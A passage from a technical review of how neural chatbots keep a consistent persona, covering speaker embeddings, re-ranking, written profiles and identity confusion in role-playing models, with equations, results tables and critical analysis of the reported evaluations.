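$$\log p(R \mid M, v) + \lambda \log p(M \mid R) + \gamma |R|$$

The first term measures how probable the reply is for this speaker. The second measures how probable the message is given the reply, as estimated by a separate network trained with messages and replies swapped. The third depends on the reply's length, $|R|$. Each extra word multiplies the reply's probability by a number below 1, so long replies tend to score lower, and a positive $\gamma$ compensates for this.

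The second term works against bland replies because they could follow almost anything. Given only the reply "Twenty-five", a reader would have a fair chance of guessing that the question was about age, but "I don't know" gives no such clue. Suppose the swapped network assigns the question a log probability of −5 after "Twenty-five" and −9 after "I don't know". With $\lambda = 0.5$ and length left aside, the printed scores become

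$$-1.64 + 0.5 \times (-5) = -4.14 \qquad\qquad -0.79 + 0.5 \times (-9) = -5.29$$

and "Twenty-five" wins. With these invented values, any $\lambda$ above about 0.21 is enough.

The term has a basis in information theory. Instead of the most probable reply, the 2015 method looks for the reply with the highest mutual information with the message, which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance:

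$$\log \frac{p(M, R)}{p(M)\,p(R)} = \log p(R \mid M) - \log p(R)$$

Subtracting $\log p(R)$ penalises replies that are common whatever the message. If a weight $\lambda$ controls the size of the penalty, Bayes' theorem turns the score into

$$(1-\lambda)\log p(R \mid M) + \lambda \log p(M \mid R) - \lambda \log p(M)$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it can be dropped. Dividing the rest by $1-\lambda$ gives the first two terms of the 2016 score, without the speaker vector and with $\lambda$ rescaled.

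The program can't use this score during the beam search because the swapped network needs a complete reply. It can only choose among the candidates from the first stage, so if they are all bland, the winner will be too. According to the survey, re-ranking therefore reduces blandness but doesn't eliminate it.

Re-ranking does little to keep the speaker's identity stable. The swapped network receives no speaker vector, so its score cannot reflect whether a reply suits the speaker. It would give the question "Where are you from?" about the same probability whether the reply was "I'm from Texas" or "I'm from England". Li and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to maximise BLEU, which does not measure consistency.

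Re-ranking may even make contradictions more likely. "I don't know" is compatible with nearly every other answer, but replacing it with a specific age or city adds a claim that another answer can contradict. The second term also depends on the exact wording of the message, so rewording the message can change the order of the candidates through that term too. Any protection against these contradictions has to come from the speaker vector in the first term.

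### One question, two speakers

Li and colleagues picked ten Twitter users at random and had the model answer "Where is your hometown?" as each of them. As user 2 it answered "I'm from Manchester", and as user 7 "I'm from LA". The version without speaker vectors answered "I was born in Canada."

The network that reads the question receives no speaker information, so it produces the same vector for both users. The network that writes the reply starts from that vector and looks up the user's row in the table of speakers. Both replies begin with "I'm from", but the hidden states must then make different words likely, because the two users' vectors have been shifting the gates in different directions since the first word.

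An example with invented numbers shows why this helps when the question is reworded. Suppose the next word can only be "Manchester" or "LA", and the model converts its raw scores for them into probabilities in the usual way. The table gives one city's lead over the other, first for the original question and then for a rewording that shifts the scores by 0.8 in Manchester's favour.

| Speaker | Original question | Reworded question |
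|---|---|---|
| No speaker vector | LA by 0.5 (62%) | Manchester by 0.3 (57%) |
| User 2 | Manchester by 2.0 (88%) | Manchester by 2.8 (94%) |
| User 7 | LA by 2.5 (92%) | LA by 1.7 (85%) |

The rewording affects all three rows equally, but the top answer changes only in the first. A model with a speaker vector is still sensitive to wording, but the vector gives one answer a lead large enough to survive a rewording if it carries enough information about the subject. If user 7's vector had put LA ahead by only 0.6, the rewording would still have changed the answer.

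A larger lead also reduces contradictions that come from random sampling. If the model samples its answer to the original question twice, the two answers differ 47% of the time without a speaker vector and 14% of the time with user 7's vector.

The other answers from the ten users suggest that the vectors capture more than location. In the answers generated for user 6, the speaker came from Texas, worked in customer service and had eaten Mexican food. In those for user 9, the speaker worked at a "gas station", an American term, but had eaten "spag bol", British slang for spaghetti bolognese. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, but one might expect such a mix from a vector that holds little information about where the user lives. Li and colleagues describe their model as a trade-off between a model of one person and a general model of conversation, and the general model seems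 to supply whatever the vector doesn't specify.

### Speaking differently to different people

People also adapt to whoever they are talking to. In *Friends*, Ross speaks differently to his sister Monica than to Rachel, with whom he has an on-and-off romance. The second model, the Speaker-Addressee Model, therefore combines the vectors of the speaker $i$ and the addressee $j$:

$$V_{i,j} = \tanh(W_1 v_i + W_2 v_j)$$

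(The published equation ends in $v_2$ instead of $v_j$, a misprint that *Teaching Machines to Converse* repeats.) The result again has $K$ numbers and replaces $v_i$ in the gate equations. Because $W_1$ and $W_2$ are different matrices, the vector for Ross talking to Rachel differs from the vector for Rachel talking to Ross.

The Twitter data identified only the person replying, so Li and colleagues tested this model on the 69,565 turns from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. They started with an ordinary model trained for ten passes over the film subtitles. They copied its word vectors and LSTM weights into the new model, initialized the character vectors randomly, and trained for five more passes on the scripts.

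When Leonard asked "Do you love me?", the model replied as Penny, "Of course, I love you, Leonard." Replying to Monica as Chandler, it said he wanted to marry her. Replying to Ross as Rachel, it added the stage direction "kisses him", which used the correct pronoun for Ross.

Thirteen characters make 156 possible pairings of speaker and addressee, but the model needs only 13 vectors. It can also produce replies for two people who never spoke to each other in the data, if people with similar vectors did. However, the sum inside the brackets has no separate term for the relationship. When Ross talks to Rachel, his term is the same as it would be with any other addressee, and hers is the same as with any other speaker. Anything specific to the pair has to arise in the $\tanh$ and the later stages of the network. That may be hard to learn from so few scripts, and adding the addressee did not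 significantly improve on the Speaker Model.

Adapting to the addressee is risky for a chatbot that should have one stable identity. The formula does not separate traits that should vary with the listener, such as tone, from facts that should stay the same, such as age. In principle, a change of addressee could therefore alter the chatbot's stated age as easily as its tone.

### What the vector contains, and who can have one

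Li and colleagues write that their model groups users by traits such as age and country, but they support this with sample replies and do not analyse the vectors. In *Personalized Dialogue Generation with Diversified Traits*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2019) object that it is unclear how such a vector captures personality, since everything about a person is mixed together in one list of numbers. Because of this mixing, a developer can't look up a person's age in the vector and correct it.

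Later work suggests what such a vector contains. Cho and Cheong (2026), in *Personality Latents*, also learned a vector for each person from that person's writing, without any labels. They left the weights of an existing language model unchanged and trained a small additional network to turn the vector into 24 artificial "words" that precede the prompt. After training, they found that a simple linear formula could recover people's Myers–Briggs personality types from the vectors, though imperfectly. Given a random thinker and a random feeler, it could tell which was which 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But none of the ten directions in which the vectors varied most was significantly related to any of the four personality scales, so these traits were not the main differences between people that the vectors recorded.

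Cho and Cheong also warn that a model trained only to predict people's text may learn to ignore the vectors and treat everyone alike. They therefore penalize the model unless a person's own vector predicts that person's text better, by a set margin, than another person's vector does. The Speaker Model has no such safeguard. Its varied answers to the hometown question show that it used the vectors, but not how strongly it used them for each speaker or subject.

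A learned vector also requires plenty of text from the person it represents, which Zheng and colleagues consider the other main weakness of the approach. *Tartan (2018)*, a chatbot for open-ended conversation, tried using vectors for its users to suggest topics. The model matched fewer than 10% of test utterances to the right user, and its developers dropped it, blaming the small number of utterances from each user.

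The Speaker Model's table has no row for someone who is absent from the training data. Li and colleagues did not face this problem in their experiments because they drew their test conversations from the same 74,003 users. In *Multi-Task Learning for Speaker-Role Adaptation in Neural Conversation Models*, Luan and colleagues (2017) reduced the need for recorded conversations by also training on other text by the same person. The model learns to reproduce that text with the same network that it uses to write replies, so some of the person's style carries over to its replies.

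Cho and Cheong's method can add a person after training has ended. A second network estimates a vector from some of the newcomer's posts, and 60 further training steps then adjust only that vector. This takes about 30 seconds, compared with the month that Li and colleagues needed to train their model. The method still needs the newcomer's own posts, so a developer who wants an invented character first needs a stock of lines for it, like those the television scripts provided for Ross and Rachel.

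## How much more consistent did speaker embeddings make the answers?

The evidence suggests that speaker embeddings made the answers slightly more consistent, but nobody measured how often the model still contradicted itself. Li and colleagues reported perplexity and BLEU for both of their models and ran a human comparison for the Speaker Model. They concede in their conclusion that the gains are "not spectacular".

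### Perplexity and BLEU

The table compares the Speaker Model with the same network without speaker vectors. BLEU is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Data and score | No speaker vector | Speaker Model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, perplexity | 47.2 | 42.2 | −11% |
| Twitter, BLEU without re-ranking | 0.92 | 1.12 | +22% |
| Twitter, BLEU with re-ranking | 1.41 | 1.66 | +18% |
| Television, perplexity | 27.3 | 25.4 | −7% |
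| Television, BLEU without re-ranking | 1.60 | 1.82 | +14% |
| Television, BLEU with re-ranking | 1.70 | 1.90 | +12% |

On the television scripts, the Speaker-Addressee Model performed about the same as the Speaker Model, with a perplexity of 25.0 and BLEU scores of 1.83 without re-ranking and 1.88 with it.

Some of the percentages that Li and colleagues printed do not match their scores. They give the gain from 1.41 to 1.66 as 11.7%, but it is about 18%. Their introduction mentions an improvement of up to 12% in perplexity, while the largest fall in their results is 10.6%. (The 12% may be the same result calculated the other way round, since 47.2 is 12% more than 42.2.)

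The first of these errors affects one of their conclusions, that speaker vectors helped more without re-ranking than with it. They attribute this to persona models being less bland to begin with, which leaves less for re-ranking to improve. With the correct percentage, the two gains on Twitter are close, and in BLEU points the gain with re-ranking is larger (0.25 compared with 0.20).

The fall in perplexity is a real improvement. The Speaker Model gave each word people actually wrote about 12% more probability on average, which makes a ten-word reply about three times as probable. But a model can predict someone's words better just by learning that they often write "haha", without learning where they live. Al-Rfou, Pickett and colleagues (2016) object in *Conversational Contextual Cues* that perplexity and BLEU measure only fluency and do not penalise replies that make no sense in the conversation.

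The BLEU scores are low partly because each message had only one human reply to compare with. Li and colleagues chose this because further replies would have had to come from other people, with other personas. On a different set of Twitter conversations with up to ten human replies per message, their model without speaker vectors scored 5.82. Replies written by people scored 6.08, though with one fewer reply to match against. If BLEU barely separates people from a chatbot that contradicts itself about where it lives, a gain of 0.2 points is weak evidence of better consistency. Re-ranking, which uses no information about the speaker, raised BLEU on Twitter by 0.49 points on its own, more than twice the gain from speaker vectors alone.

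### The human comparison

Li and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge whether answers were consistent with each other rather than whether they were true, since crowdworkers can't be expected to know where an ordinary Twitter user lives. They collected 24 pairs of questions that a coherent speaker should answer consistently, such as "Are you vegan or vegetarian?" and "Do you eat beef?" The Speaker Model answered each pair as 20 randomly chosen users, which gave 480 pairs of answers. The model without speaker vectors answered the same questions, and both models used re-ranking.

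Judges saw four answers at a time, two from each system, with the two systems in random order. They gave a system 2 points if it was more consistent, 1 if it was only somewhat more consistent, and 0 for a tie. The other system received the same score with a minus sign. Five judges rated each comparison. Li and colleagues averaged their scores and sorted the averages, which could range from −2 to 2, into five bands, each 0.8 wide. An average of about 1.2 or more therefore counted as a clear win, and an average within about 0.4 of zero counted as a tie, whether the judges had seen no difference or had disagreed.

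With ties discarded, the Speaker Model was more consistent in 56.7% of the comparisons and the model without speaker vectors in 43.3%. Most of these differences were slight. The Speaker Model was clearly more consistent in 6.1% of cases, and the other model in 1.6%. The ratio is nearly four to one, but it rests on few cases, only about 29 against 8 even if the percentages are taken over all 480 comparisons.

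Other accounts describe this result quite differently. *Teaching Machines to Converse* reports a 34.68% gain in relative consistency, from a comparison with the same numbers of questions and answers but a different scoring method. This figure compares the two systems' average scores, 1.33 and 0.99 out of a possible 5, so it doesn't mean that contradictions fell by a third. It is close to the published result, since 56.7 is 31% more than 43.3. Xing (2018), in *Examining Personality Differences in Chit-Chat Sequence to Sequence Conversational Agents*, describes the Speaker Model as 4.5% better in consistency, which appears to be the difference between 6.1 and 1.6.

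Judges only compared the two models, so we can't tell from the test how often either contradicted itself. To simplify, we can suppose that a system won whenever its answers were consistent and the other's were not, that every other case was a tie, and that the two systems' contradictions were independent. A win rate of 56.7% would then fit equally well with a fall in the rate of contradiction from 50% to 43%, from 90% to 87%, or from 10% to 8%. The number of ties would help narrow this down, but Li and colleagues don't report it.

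The number of ties also affects how easily chance could explain the result. The 56.7% figure would be nearly three standard errors above an even split if there were no ties, and about two if half the comparisons were ties.

Even that is probably too generous, because the comparisons were not independent. The model without speaker vectors had no information about which user to imitate, and beam search is deterministic, so it presumably gave the same two answers in all 20 comparisons for a question pair. If so, the 480 comparisons contained only 24 different pairs of answers from that model. If it contradicted itself on just one question pair, that could have given the Speaker Model up to 20 wins.

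It is also unclear how far the result applies to reworded questions. The examples Li and colleagues give are related questions with different right answers, such as one about country and one about city. They don't say how many of the 24 pairs were paraphrases or report separate results for those pairs.

### A consistent user and an inconsistent one

Li and colleagues also printed the Speaker Model's answers to eight questions when speaking as two arbitrarily selected users. The table gives shortened versions of these answers. User 2's last answer follows the version in the dissertation.

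| Question | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Where is your hometown? | England | Indonesia |
| Where are you from? | England | England |
| In which city do you live now? | London | Jakarta |
| In which country do you live now? | England | Indonesia |
| What is your major? | Business | Business |
| What did you study in college? | Business studies | Psychology |
| How old are you? | 18 | 18 |
| What is your age? | 18 | 16 |

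The answers for User 1 are what the method was meant to produce. All eight could be true of one person, including those to the paraphrased questions about age and study. User 2 is a partial success. The model matched Jakarta with Indonesia, which is better than matching Los Angeles with England, but it changed its answers about where the user was from, what they studied and how old they were. Someone might come from England and live in Jakarta, but the two ages the model gave, 16 and 18, can't both be true.

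Li and colleagues see such results as a trade-off between the individual speaker and the general model. The network's shared weights come from about 25 million training sequences, while each user's vector comes mainly from a few hundred, so the model gives the answer most common among users unless the vector strongly favours another. Xing also says that the model has to balance general replies against speaker-specific ones, and that it sometimes gives up the speaker-specific reply.

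User 2's answers fit this interpretation. Asked "Where are you from?", the model replied "England, you?" as User 2, exactly as the Twitter model without speaker vectors had. Because the training data has a British bias, the most common answer was also the right one for User 1. For an Indonesian user, the speaker vector and the training data make different countries more likely. User 1 may therefore look more consistent partly because they resemble most users in the training data, in which case the vector explains less of the consistency.

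When the model gave hometowns for ten randomly chosen users, five answers were English, three were American, and two were evasive ("My hometown" and "I was born here"). When asked which company they worked for, none of the ten named one. User 4 gave the same answer as the model without speaker vectors, "I work for a company", and Li and colleagues marked three of the other answers as poor. One would expect such answers if the vectors mainly record how people talk. These examples show that the model answers differently for different users, but not whether it gives the same answer twice for the same user.

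Small sets of examples can also be misleading. The dissertation reprints the conversation with the Twitter model that had no speaker vectors, but the answers differ from the published ones. In the reprint, the model's answers are 16 both times for its age and psychology both times for what it studied, which is more consistent than the Speaker Model was as User 2. The dissertation doesn't explain the difference.

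### Stable voices without stable facts

A persona includes both facts and a way of speaking, and a speaker vector may be better at capturing the way of speaking. Xing and Fernández (2018), in *Automatic Evaluation of Neural Personality-based Chatbots*, tested this with the Big Five, a standard set of five personality scores: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They rebuilt the Speaker Model and trained it first on film subtitles, then on scripts from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. The model then replied to about 2.5 million subtitle lines as each of 13 characters.

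Xing and Fernández removed the 100 most common replies, which all the characters shared, and drew 250 samples of 500 replies for each character. An existing program estimated each sample's five personality scores from its word choice. They then trained a classifier to identify each sample's character from these scores. If the characters all sounded alike, the classifier would do no better than chance.

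The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of a character's samples that the classifier found with the share of its guesses that were right. A perfect score is 1.

| Series | Chance | Speaker Model | Real scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Friends* | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.69 |

The Speaker Model gave its characters distinguishable voices, though they were much less distinct than in the scripts. The results varied widely between characters. Xing's thesis, which reports the same experiment at greater length, gives an F1 score of 0.87 for Sheldon, the most distinctive character in the scripts, and 0.22 for Howard.

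The model's replies could be distinctive without sounding like the real characters. When Xing trained the classifier on the real scripts and applied it to the model's replies, the score dropped to 0.19 for both series, barely above chance. The gap was extreme for Penny. Her replies were easy to recognise among those of the model's own characters, with a score of 0.75, but the classifier trained on the real Penny's lines scored only 0.03 on them. Xing suggests that the scripts were too few or the personality estimates too imprecise.

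An invented voice would be enough for a chatbot that only needs to be the same person every time. But the experiment measured personality, which in psychology doesn't include facts such as where someone lives or how old they are. Each set of scores also describes 500 replies together, so the scores are little help in comparing any two replies. A character could give a different age in every reply and still have a stable personality score.

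In Xing's experiment on the television scripts, speaker vectors lowered perplexity from 40.68 to 38.78, or by about 5%, compared with 7% in the original study by Li and colleagues. Xing had trained on far fewer subtitles, which may explain the smaller improvement.

### How much text a speaker needs

Speaker vectors work best for people who have written a great deal. Li and colleagues required at least 60 exchanges per user. Al-Rfou and colleagues used Reddit's 400,000 most active users, each of whom had written at least 922 comments.

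The system chose replies instead of writing them. Given a message, it had to pick the real reply from 100 candidates, the other 99 of which were random comments from elsewhere on Reddit. With only the message, it was right 49% of the time. On this task, adding a vector for the person replying helped more than adding up to 25 earlier messages from the conversation, raising accuracy to 61% rather than 56%. Adding both raised it to 64%.

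This is stronger evidence than Li and colleagues had that a vector can hold useful information about a person, but it is not evidence of consistency. The wrong candidates came from all over Reddit, so a vector that recorded only someone's favourite subjects would often have been enough to rule them out.

The vectors also began to influence the predictions only after more than 100 million training examples. They helped much less in a simpler version of the network, where they raised accuracy from 48% to 53%. Al-Rfou and colleagues explain that a network can often find the right reply from the message and conversation alone, so training does little to make it learn about the author. Their better version also had to predict the reply from the author's vector alone, which forced the vector to carry information.

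In *Multi-Task Learning for Speaker-Role Adaptation in Neural Conversation Models*, Luan and colleagues tested their method of learning from a person's other writing on 20 Twitter users. They trained a model on about 4 million conversations by 7,000 other people, then trained it to reproduce the 20 users' single posts, about 10,300 per person. They used the 20 users' conversations only for testing.

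The automatic scores improved substantially. Perplexity fell 29%, from 61.17 to 43.21, and BLEU rose 72%, from 1.31 to 2.25. These gains are about three times as large as those Li and colleagues got on Twitter. Human judges, however, preferred the new model only slightly. Luan and colleagues showed them five real tweets by the target user and asked which of two replies the same person was more likely to have written. The new model received an average preference of 0.514, compared with 0.486 for the standard model. The difference was statistically significant but tiny compared with the gain in BLEU. Five tweets may have been too few to convey someone's style, as Luan and colleagues point out. Still, the result is a reason not to read much into the Speaker Model's automatic scores.

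The experiment also suggests that the perplexity gains came mostly from capturing a user's style or role. They were largest for users with a distinctive style or role, such as a technical support worker and someone who constantly used exclamation marks. They were much smaller for users who mostly chatted about daily life, where questions about home and work come up.

Microsoft put a persona-based reply generator into XiaoIce, its social chatbot, alongside components that retrieve existing replies. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) reports that the neural generator increased the coverage of the system's responses by 20%. Wider coverage is a practical reason to use such a model, but it is a separate benefit from consistency.

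A new product poses a harder problem than any of these experiments because it has no past conversations. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* notes that conversations for a given persona may not be available, and Luan and colleagues say the same of roles such as doctor or travel agent. A developer could use an existing user's vector, but would then have to question the model to learn facts such as where the new assistant lives, and might get inconsistent answers. The developer also could not correct a wrong answer by editing the vector.

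Li and colleagues wrote that they ultimately wanted to take the profile of any person, not known in advance, and generate conversation in that person's manner. The Speaker Model cannot take such a profile as input. Xing and Fernández came slightly closer by replacing the speaker's vector with one calculated from the five personality scores, which a developer can set by hand. They tried five invented personalities, each with one very high score and four average ones, and the classifier told their replies apart with an average F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.19 by chance. A developer could use this model to choose how extraverted a chatbot sounds, but not to specify where it lives.

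## Does it work better to write the persona down?

If the persona is written down, a developer can decide where a chatbot lives and correct the entry later. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Assigning Personality/Identity to a Chatting Machine for Coherent Conversation Generation*. They used a profile, which is a persona written as attribute and value pairs or a few sentences. Their profile was a small table for a character named Wang Zai, a three-year-old boy who plays the piano. Because the table supplied the facts about him, they avoided the shortage of data per speaker and needed no conversations by Wang Zai. The model learned how to converse from 9.7 million pairs of posts and replies on Weibo, a Chinese social network.

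### Looking up the answer

A component called the profile detector first estimates whether a message concerns the chatbot's own profile. "How old are you?" should get a probability near 1, and "How old is your father?" a probability near 0. If $z = 1$ means that the profile applies, the probability of a reply $y$ to a message $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = P(z=0 \mid x)\,P^{\text{general}}(y \mid x) + P(z=1 \mid x)\,P^{\text{profile}}(y \mid x, v)$$

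An ordinary sequence-to-sequence model writes the reply when the profile doesn't apply. Otherwise, the detector picks the most probable attribute, such as age, and passes its value $v$ to a separate decoder.

That decoder has to write a sentence that contains the value. An ordinary decoder writes from left to right and may never produce it, so this one starts with the value, writes backwards to the beginning of the sentence, and then writes forwards to the end. Starting from "piano", it could add "the", "playing", "at", "good", "am" and "I", in that order.

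Training it was difficult because few of the Weibo replies contain the values in Wang Zai's profile. Qian and colleagues therefore used a program to find the word in each training reply whose vector was most similar to that of the profile value. If the profile value is "piano" and the reply comes from someone who plays the violin, the program picks "violin", and the decoder learns to generate the rest of the reply in both directions from that word.

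In this design, the wording of a question can affect which attribute the detector picks, but once it has picked age, the value is 3 however the user phrased the question. The detector is therefore the weak point. On 600 messages that people wrote for the test, its accuracy was 82% at deciding whether the profile applied, and 70.5% when it also had to pick the attribute.

Qian and colleagues also tested consistency by asking three questions about the same attribute, such as how old the chatbot was and whether it was 15 yet. A model passed only if all three replies agreed with the profile. Their model passed 60.8% of the 240 tests, and a plain sequence-to-sequence model passed 2.1%.

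The size of that gap is misleading because the plain model never received the profile. If it had given its age as 18 all three times, it would have been consistent but still failed. A fairer comparison is with a version that looked up the stored value and replied with only that, which passed 58.3% of the tests. Nearly all the consistency therefore came from the lookup. The special decoder mainly made the replies more varied. All three were worded differently in 33.3% of the tests, compared with 2.1% for the bare values.

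A table of attributes also takes work to extend. The first six attributes required about 200 handwritten search patterns and 76,930 hand-labelled examples, and four more, including hobby and employer, required another 79 patterns. Some questions have no matching entry in the table. Qian and colleagues give the example of a chatbot playing a five-year-old boy, which would have to work out from his age whether he is married.

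### Personas in sentences

Zhang and colleagues wrote their personas as ordinary sentences, which can include facts that don't fit a fixed list of attributes. The sample persona they showed to crowdworkers was a vegetarian who liked swimming and whose father used to work for Ford. Each persona has at least five sentences of up to 15 words. Their dataset, Persona-Chat, contains 164,356 utterances from conversations between crowdworkers playing assigned characters.

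Zhang and colleagues were concerned that people would copy phrases from their persona into the chat, so that a model could do well by matching words. Software rejected messages that copied the persona outright, and another group of crowdworkers rewrote every persona in different words. "My father worked for Ford" could become "My dad worked in the car industry", but "My dad was employed by Ford" was too close. A rewrite could also state a related fact, so a basketball fan might become a fan of Michael Jordan. With both versions, the researchers could check whether a model used the meaning of a persona or only its vocabulary.

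The simplest way to use such a profile is to put it before the conversation and feed the whole text to the network. A sequence-to-sequence model then has to compress the profile and the conversation into a single fixed-length vector.

The alternative, attention, compares the conversation with each profile sentence and draws most on the closest ones. If $q$ is the vector for the conversation and $p_i$ is the vector for profile sentence $i$, then

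$$q^+ = q + \sum_i s_i p_i \qquad\qquad s_i = \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(q, p_i))}{\sum_j \exp(\text{sim}(q, p_j))}$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The weights $s_i$ add up to 1. A ranking model then compares $q^+$ with replies from the training data and outputs the closest one.

Suppose, to invent a small case, that each vector has three numbers. The first stands for pets, the second for cats (positive) or dogs (negative), and the third for writing. The question "Do you have a pet?" is $(1, 0, 0)$. The profile contains "I have two cats", which is $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, and "I am a writer", which is $(0, 0, 1)$. Their similarities to the question are 0.8 and 0, which gives weights of 0.69 and 0.31:

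$$q^+ = (1, 0, 0) + 0.69\,(0.8, 0.6, 0) + 0.31\,(0, 0, 1) = (1.55, 0.41, 0.31)$$

| Candidate reply | Vector | Similarity to $q$ | Similarity to $q^+$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have a cat | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| I have a dog | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| I have no pets | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The profile breaks the tie between the cat and the dog, but "I have no pets" still scores highest. Attention gives more weight to replies on the right subject, whether or not they are true. In one of the published test chats, the model's profile said "I have two cats", but its first reply began "I do not have pets."

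Zhang and colleagues also built a generative version, which writes new replies. It repeats the attention step at every word, so the profile can influence the whole reply, as a speaker vector can.

### Did the profiles help?

Written profiles helped when they shared words with the conversation. The table shows perplexity for the models that write replies. For the models that choose replies, it shows how often they picked the real next reply out of 20 candidates, where guessing would score 5%.

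| Model | No profile | Original profile | Reworded profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes, profile placed in the input | 38.1 | 40.5 | 40.7 |
| Writes, attention to the profile | 38.1 | 34.5 | 38.2 |
| Chooses, simple word matching | 21% | 41% | 21% |
| Chooses, attention to the profile | 32% | 51% | 35% |

Placing the profile in the input made predictions slightly worse. Attention lowered perplexity by 9%, but this gain disappeared when the profile was reworded, as did the gain from simple word matching. Only the ranking model with attention kept some of its gain, and it had to be trained on reworded profiles to do so. When trained on the original profiles, it scored 30% on the reworded ones, slightly below its score with no profile. Models meant to make chatbots less sensitive to wording were therefore quite sensitive to the wording of the profile.

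The crowdworkers who rated the models' consistency also rated their fluency and engagingness from 1 to 5, then guessed which of two profiles belonged to their partner. The ranking model in this test also used replies from similar past conversations.

| Speaker | Fluency | Engagingness | Consistency | Profile guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 | 4.25 | 4.36 | 95% |
| Writes, no profile | 3.17 | 3.18 | 2.98 | 51% |
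| Writes, with profile | 3.08 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 72% |
| Chooses, no profile | 3.81 | 3.88 | 3.36 | 59% |
| Chooses, with profile | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 81% |

The clearest effect is in the last column, where both increases are more than three standard errors, so the profiles were certainly evident in the conversations. The ranking model's drop in engagingness, from 3.88 to 3.50, is about two and a half standard errors and probably real. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models with a persona score higher on consistency, but those gains may be due to chance.

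A chatbot can mention its profile often enough for a partner to recognise it and still sometimes contradict it. The chatbot playing a writer with two cats denied having pets, but it also talked repeatedly about writing novels, so anyone choosing between two profiles would probably have picked the right one.

### Pretrained models

Placing the profile in the input began to work once models were first trained on a lot of text. Wolf, Sanh and colleagues (2019), in *TransferTransfo*, started with a language model already trained on more than 7,000 books and trained it further on Persona-Chat. The model was a Transformer, a network in which each word can draw directly on every earlier word, so the profile no longer had to pass through a single vector. Its input was the profile sentences followed by the last few utterances, with each word marked as belonging to the profile, the first speaker or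 the second speaker.

On a hidden test set from a 2018 competition, this model reached a perplexity of 16.3 and picked the real reply 80.7% of the time. The competition's best baseline model reached 29.8 and 55.2%. Wolf and colleagues changed the network, the pretraining and the markers together, so their results don't show which change mattered most. They report only prediction scores, which don't measure how often the model contradicted its profile.

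When choosing among candidate replies, they found that giving more weight to a classifier that judged whether a reply fitted its context kept the replies closer to the profile but made the conversation less varied.

### Taking the partner's identity

The best evidence that a written persona was not enough comes from *Am I Me or You?* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2021). The researchers further trained BlenderBot, a leading open-domain chatbot of the time with 2.7 billion parameters, on conversations from a fantasy role-playing game. The model's input included both characters' names and descriptions of its own character and the setting. Crowdworkers chatted with each version of the model about 100 times and marked every reply in which it mistook its identity.

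In one example, the model played a guest who meets a thief in a barn. When the thief said he meant no harm, the model replied, "I am not your friend, I am your thief!" For the last word, it gave "thief" a probability of 0.39 and "guest" 0.23. In another example, the model played a kitchen helper talking to a hunter and described itself as a poor hunter.

| System | Replies with mistaken identity | Conversations with mistaken identity |
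|---|---|---|
| Short context | 6.45% | 35.1% |
| Long context | 7.35% | 38.4% |
| Short context, re-ranking | 5.56% | 34.7% |
| Long context, repeated attention | 4.00% | 23.8% |
| Short context, repeated attention and re-ranking | 2.23% | 14.7% |
| Long context, repeated attention and re-ranking | 3.60% | 21.9% |
| Humans | 1.34% | 5% |

With an error in 6.45% of replies, about a third of conversations six or seven replies long would contain at least one error, if the errors are independent.

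A longer context didn't solve the problem. The standard version took only the last 128 tokens (words or parts of words) as input, so the role description dropped out as the conversation grew, which could have explained the errors. Shuster and colleagues extended the limit to 1,024 tokens, enough for the description and the whole conversation. The errors became slightly more frequent, though the increase is small enough to be chance.

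Repeated attention helped more. The network attends to the whole input as usual, then attends again, once or more, to only the characters and the setting. A further experiment suggests why this works. When the long-context model attended a second time to everything, including the conversation, an automatic score for staying in character did not improve (88.3, from 88.4). When the second pass left out the conversation, the score rose to 91.8. The partner's words seem to draw attention away from the role description, and a longer context includes more of them.

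To re-rank candidate replies, Shuster and colleagues scored them with a classifier they had trained to recognise which character was speaking. Re-ranking did little by itself, partly because beam search often produces nearly identical candidates. Combined with repeated attention, it cut the rate of mistaken identity per reply by about 65%, to 2.23%.

That is a real improvement, though the 2.23% may slightly overstate it because it is the best result among many systems. The same combination with a long context had a rate of 3.60%. Even the best system still mistook its identity in about one conversation in seven, compared with one in twenty for humans. Contradictions of all kinds fell less, from 8.3% of replies to 5.3%.

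### Naming the character and speaking as the character

Changing the training worked less well. Shuster and colleagues used unlikelihood training to lower the probability of words that made a reply sound like the wrong character. The model mistook its identity in 7.13% of replies when they penalised only the worst word in each reply, and in 10.51% when they penalised every offending word. They suspect that too many other, unpenalised words led to the same mistake.

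They also trained a model both to write replies and to name the speaker of a given line. It picked the right character out of 427 in 87.4% of cases. Yet it took on the wrong identity in 10% of its replies and 49% of its conversations, more than the model without the extra training.

Shuster and colleagues leave open how to turn the ability to identify a speaker into the ability to speak in character. This is probably hard because the two tasks use the same information differently. To name a speaker, two additional layers read the network's internal state, so the identity only has to be present there in a form they can detect. To speak in character, the network has to use that identity when it calculates the probability of the next word, and the naming task doesn't reward it for doing so.

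The naming task is also easier in one respect, because the network gets a finished line that a person wrote in character. When it writes its own reply, it has to choose between "guest" and "thief" without a finished line to work from. Its input contains both words, and the most recent line is the thief's.

### Written personas in large language models

These results come from older systems. A developer today can give a large language model a persona by describing it in the prompt, and the model will usually follow it far better than BlenderBot did. But mistaken identity still occurs, at least when two models talk to each other.

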